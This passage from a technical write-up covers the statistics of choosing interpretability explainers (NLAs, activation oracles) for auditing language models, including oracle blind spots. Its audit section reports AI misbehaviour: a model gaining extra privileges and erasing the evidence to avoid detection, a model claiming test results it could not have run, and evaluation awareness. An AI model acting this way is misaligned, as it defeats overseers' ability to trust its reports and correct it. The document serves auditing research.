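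Trying more combinations makes this worse. A team that tests ten checkpoints with two wordings of the question and three choices of token position has 60 candidates. If their scores were independent, the highest would be about 71 per cent on average.

In practice, all ten checkpoints usually answer the same items, and checkpoints from one run tend to get the same items right. If the scores of any two checkpoints have a correlation of ρ, the expected best score is

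$$60 + 1.54\times 4.9\times\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, that comes to 65.3 per cent, and with a correlation of 0.8, it comes to 63.4 per cent. An unusually easy set of items raises all ten scores together, so it doesn't favour any one of them. But each score still has a standard error of 4.9 points as an estimate of true accuracy, because the whole set may be easier or harder than the auditors' real questions.

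A checkpoint that scores far above its neighbours deserves suspicion. Kaur and colleagues chose epoch 11 because of its 52.8 per cent win rate, but epoch 10 scored only 39.5 per cent and epoch 12 only 42.8. Averaging each held-out score with those of its two neighbours removes the spike and leaves a plateau between about 42 and 47 per cent from epoch 7 onwards.

### How many items a comparison needs

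Telling an accuracy of 60 per cent from one of 65 takes a surprisingly large test. With separate items for each checkpoint, a 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, the number of items per checkpoint is

$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2\times\frac{0.6\times 0.4+0.65\times 0.35}{0.05^2}\approx 1{,}470$$

Pairing reduces this number. If both checkpoints answer the same items, only those that exactly one of them gets right can separate them. Let *d* be the share of such items and δ the true difference in accuracy. Then

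$$n \approx 7.85\times\frac{d-\delta^2}{\delta^2}$$

If only the first checkpoint is right on 10 per cent of items and only the second is right on 5 per cent, *d* is 0.15, and about 460 items are enough.

Choosing a checkpoint requires less evidence than proving it is better. If two checkpoints have true scores of 65 and 60 per cent and are tested on 100 separate items each, the better one will score higher about three times in four, and the wrong choice is five points worse. A small test can therefore be worth running, even though it could not support a published claim that the winner is better.

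These calculations assume that the items are independent. The secret-word test of Bazzani and Mossing has 20 target models with 100 prompts each, which looks like 2,000 items. But if an explainer can read "moon" from one prompt, it can probably read it from others. Even with a correlation of only 0.1 between results for the same word, the test is worth

$$\frac{2000}{1+99\times 0.1}\approx 183$$

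independent items. Adding more secret words would help much more than adding prompts.

### Differences between training runs

More test items can't remove the variation caused by a training run's random seed. When Bazzani and Mossing added their factuality reward to three NLAs, they compared each new NLA with the checkpoint it started from, which largely cancelled out the existing differences between seeds.

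Three pairs still leave a lot of uncertainty. If the improvements were 2, 5 and 8 points, the mean would be 5, but the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about −2.5 to +12.5.

Results on one of their tests varied too much between seeds to compare recipes. They gave Qwen3-8B 62 clerical tasks that it could not complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases where it reliably invented the missing fact without admitting it. A judge then checked whether explanations of the passage with the invented fact indicated that the model had made it up. They sampled 48 explanations of each passage, which averages out sampling noise but not differences between the verbalizers.

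A team can choose the best checkpoint from a single finished run without training more seeds, but it needs more seeds to support a general rule, such as stopping every future run at iteration 200.

### Missed problems and false alarms

The ranking of two checkpoints can reverse depending on which errors matter more. In this invented example, auditors use an explainer to screen 1,000 transcripts, of which 50 contain a hidden problem. The harm from errors is measured relative to one false alarm, which counts as 1.

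| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems found | 40 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| False alarms | 95 | 19 |
| Accuracy | 89.5% | 96.1% |
| Total cost if a missed problem costs 5 | 145 | 119 |
| Total cost if a missed problem costs 20 | 295 | 419 |

B has the higher accuracy, but A is the better choice whenever a missed problem is more than 7.6 times as bad as a false alarm. A is clearly better if a false alarm takes an hour to dismiss and a missed problem means releasing a model with a hidden goal. B would suit a team with so few investigators that 95 false alarms would use up all their time.

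The ranking of checkpoints can also depend on the mix of positive and negative cases in the test. Many evaluations contain equal numbers of each. Bazzani and Mossing, for example, used 438 questions where a hint had caused the error and 438 where it had not. On a balanced test, A would be 85 per cent accurate and B 79 per cent, the reverse of their order in the table. A team should therefore record the rates of missed problems and false alarms separately, then combine them according to how serious each kind of error is for its own work and its best guess of how common the problem is.

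### Why an average can hide the loss that matters

Bazzani and Mossing recommend testing NLAs on a wide range of evaluations, because different skills respond differently to longer training. Averaging the results can hide exactly those differences. The scores below are invented, but they follow the directions of change in their runs:

| Evaluation | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
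| Secret word | 30 | 45 |
| Added concept | 40 | 52 |
| Historical period | 70 | 66 |
| Method behind a mathematical answer | 50 | 38 |
| Influence of a hint | 62 | 62 |
| Average | 50.4 | 52.6 |

The late checkpoint has the higher average, but it scores 12 points lower on the test most relevant to an auditor who wants to know how a model reached its answers. The average also depends on arbitrary choices, such as how many tests of each kind someone built. Tests whose scores vary more also affect it more.

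A better rule is to set a minimum score for every skill the audit requires, then pick the checkpoint that meets all the minimums and scores best on the most important skill. The team should write this rule down before seeing any scores. Otherwise, they can easily find a reason to prefer whichever checkpoint already looks good. If no checkpoint meets all the minimums, auditors can use two checkpoints for different questions, since storing a second one takes very few resources.

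### One final test

The winning score is too high on average, so the team needs a fresh test to estimate how good the chosen checkpoint is. New items from the same tasks would correct for items that happened to favor that checkpoint. New tasks would also show whether its skill extends beyond the tasks used to select it, and they are closer to an auditor's situation. Karvonen and colleagues followed this principle when they chose the learning rate for their Claude oracle on unfamiliar tasks and reported results on different ones.

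With 400 independent items and an accuracy near 60 per cent, the final score has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. The reserved tasks should include the controls for text inversion, such as swapped activations and a reader given only the transcript.

If the checkpoint fails on the reserved tasks, the team may choose another, but those tasks have then influenced the choice and can't serve as a final test again. A team that expects to repeat the process should reserve more than one set of tasks.

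### Testing on the model under audit

A checkpoint that scores well on one target model may not score well on another, and some tests don't suit every target. The historical-period test, for example, would show little about hidden information in Claude Opus 4.8, which can date the excerpts without help. For such models, Bazzani and Mossing suggest testing other attributes that help the model predict text but that it can't reliably state. Their hint test needs a target that sometimes follows misleading hints, and the test for invented facts needs one that sometimes invents them.

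Activation oracles have another problem that the usual tests can't detect. Researchers normally train the oracle from a clean model, fine-tune a copy of that model to have a quirk, and check whether the oracle finds the quirk. A real auditor may have no clean model to start from, because unwanted behaviour can develop during pretraining or gradually over several later stages.

In a 2026 experiment, Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues trained oracles from models that already had the quirk. They used versions of OLMo-2-1B, a small open language model, with either a preference for Italian food or a fixation on military submarines. For each quirk, they had seven versions trained by different methods. They trained one oracle from an Italian-food version, one from a submarine version, and one from the ordinary model. An LLM investigator then read the oracles' descriptions of activations from unrelated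 prompts and tried to name the quirk.

The two oracles trained from quirky models rarely revealed the quirk they had started with, even in audited models that had acquired it by a different method. But each revealed the other quirk about as well as the ordinary oracle did, so neither had become worse in general. Subtracting the starting model's activations from the audited model's didn't solve the problem.

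Fornasiere and colleagues found the same pattern in the secret-word game with Gemma-2-9B. An oracle trained from a model with a secret word was much worse at finding that word than an oracle trained from the ordinary model. It also tended to do somewhat worse on models with other secret words, perhaps because all these models conceal a word. When the activations came from prompts unrelated to the game, none of the oracles found any of the secret words.

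They suggest an explanation, which they describe as an intuition. An activation from a quirky model on a prompt *x* splits roughly into three parts:

$$h(x) = \mu + q(x) + \delta(x)$$

Here μ is the model's average activation, *q*(*x*) is the part related to the quirk, and δ(*x*) represents the content of the prompt. The oracle's training answers depend only on δ(*x*), so if *q*(*x*) is present throughout training, the oracle learns to ignore it. An oracle trained from a clean model doesn't learn this, because *q*(*x*) is absent from its training data.

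Held-out loss would not reveal this blind spot, because no reference answer mentions the quirk. Choosing a different checkpoint is unlikely to remove it, since every checkpoint learns from the same activations. To measure it, a team could add a known quirk to a copy of the model it wants to audit, train an oracle from that copy, and see whether the oracle finds the quirk. Fornasiere and colleagues also recommend reporting how an oracle performs when it starts from the same model it is used to study.

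They call their experiment a worst case because the starting models showed the quirk at full strength. An oracle trained from an earlier checkpoint of the target, where the behaviour is weaker or absent, might still detect it later, but they have not tested this. The result also may not apply to NLAs, since the NLA in Anthropic's auditing game started from a copy of the quirky target and still helped auditors find the hidden motive.

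### NLAs in pre-deployment audits

Anthropic's published audits show how much checking an explanation needs before it can be treated as a finding. For Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues corroborated their case studies by using other interpretability techniques and varying the prompts. Bazzani and Mossing describe two later cases. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, NLA explanations suggested that the model was reasoning about a grader, though neither the prompt nor the output mentioned one. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to gain extra system privileges and then removed the evidence. The explanations described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. The transcript could confirm the removal, but the claim about its motive came from the NLA.

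Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, describes a more automated process. An investigator built on Claude read transcripts that monitoring had flagged as concerning and used an NLA to look for places where the model's internal state differed from or went beyond its output. Claude grouped the findings into patterns, and people reviewed the groups. Anthropic concluded that none of the patterns indicated significant misalignment.

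In one example, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that its second version "wins decisively" in its test runs, although it had no tool for running code. The explanations at those words indicated that the model was inventing the experiment. The transcript proves that the result was invented, but not that the model represented it as invented, since an NLA could have inferred the invention from the missing tool. A useful control would be to give the model a working tool and check that the explanations no longer mention invention when it runs the test.

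In another example, the model spent many simulated months supporting an emotionally dependent user and behaved well throughout. The explanations described the conversation as a graded exercise, although nobody had mentioned grading. Much later, the model's visible reasoning briefly included the possibility that the scenario was a roleplay or a consistency test. This only partly supports the explanations, because the suspicion might have arisen late in the conversation.

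An auditor who searches many explanations for something suspicious will also find false leads. In the test for invented facts on Qwen3-8B, the judge wrongly flagged about 1 per cent of explanations of honest passages. At that rate, 100 independent explanations of honest text have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one false alarm. Auditors therefore need to run the same search on ordinary transcripts for comparison. Human review helps, but people who see only the selected findings can't tell how many harmless passages would have produced similar ones.

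All the activations in this part of the Mythos 5.1 audit came from an early snapshot of the model. Later training may have changed the behaviour, its internal representation or both, so a team would have to repeat the important checks on the final weights before applying the findings to the released model.

The next system card, for Mythos 5.2, reported rates of evaluation awareness. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed audit transcripts, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. Forty-three per cent of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes behaviour, or in which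 direction.

The choice of explainer could also affect such a comparison. If each target has its own NLA, a checkpoint that mentions tests more readily than the other would raise the measured rate without any change in the target. Running both explainers on targets with known levels of awareness, for example after adding a fixed amount of a "being tested" vector, would show how much of the difference comes from the explainers.

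### When the loss is enough

Generating and grading explanations takes more work than computing the loss and gives noisier scores, but the extra work is modest compared with training an NLA. Testing ten checkpoints on five evaluations of 200 items each requires 10,000 explanations, about 1 per cent of the number that one of Bazzani and Mossing's training runs generates. Grading them adds 10,000 calls to a judge. Building good evaluations also takes people's time, but a team can reuse them for later checkpoints.

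Noise is the more serious problem. Suppose the true accuracies of ten checkpoints vary with a standard deviation of *s* points, and a score has a correlation of *r* with true accuracy. If both are normally distributed, choosing the checkpoint with the best score improves on a random choice by an average of

$$1.54\times s\times r$$

points. With *s* = 3 and accuracies near 60 per cent:

| Score used for the choice | Correlation with true accuracy | Average gain in points |
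|---|---|---|
| Test with 100 separate items | 0.52 | 2.4 |
| Test with 400 separate items | 0.77 | 3.6 |
| Loss, if weakly related to accuracy | 0.30 | 1.4 |
| Loss, if strongly related to accuracy | 0.80 | 3.7 |

The loss can therefore be a better guide than a small test of generated answers, but only if its correlation with accuracy is above 0.52. O'Neill and colleagues found some correlations below that figure, even though their conditions suited the loss. More held-out data would give a more precise estimate of the loss, but it wouldn't make the loss more relevant to accuracy.

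If the checkpoints differ by only about a point, scores on the 100-item test have a correlation of 0.2 with true accuracy, and choosing a checkpoint by those scores gains 0.3 points on average. A team that expects such small differences can keep the last checkpoint, or the one with the lowest loss, and spend its effort on the final test.

The loss may be enough to choose a checkpoint when answers are one token long, the references are known to be true, and the team has corrected for overconfidence. Otherwise, a team can run the full comparison on several of its own training runs and measure how well the loss predicts the auditing scores. If the correlation is high, the team can choose checkpoints by loss when it retrains with the same recipe, but still run the final test in case the relationship changes.
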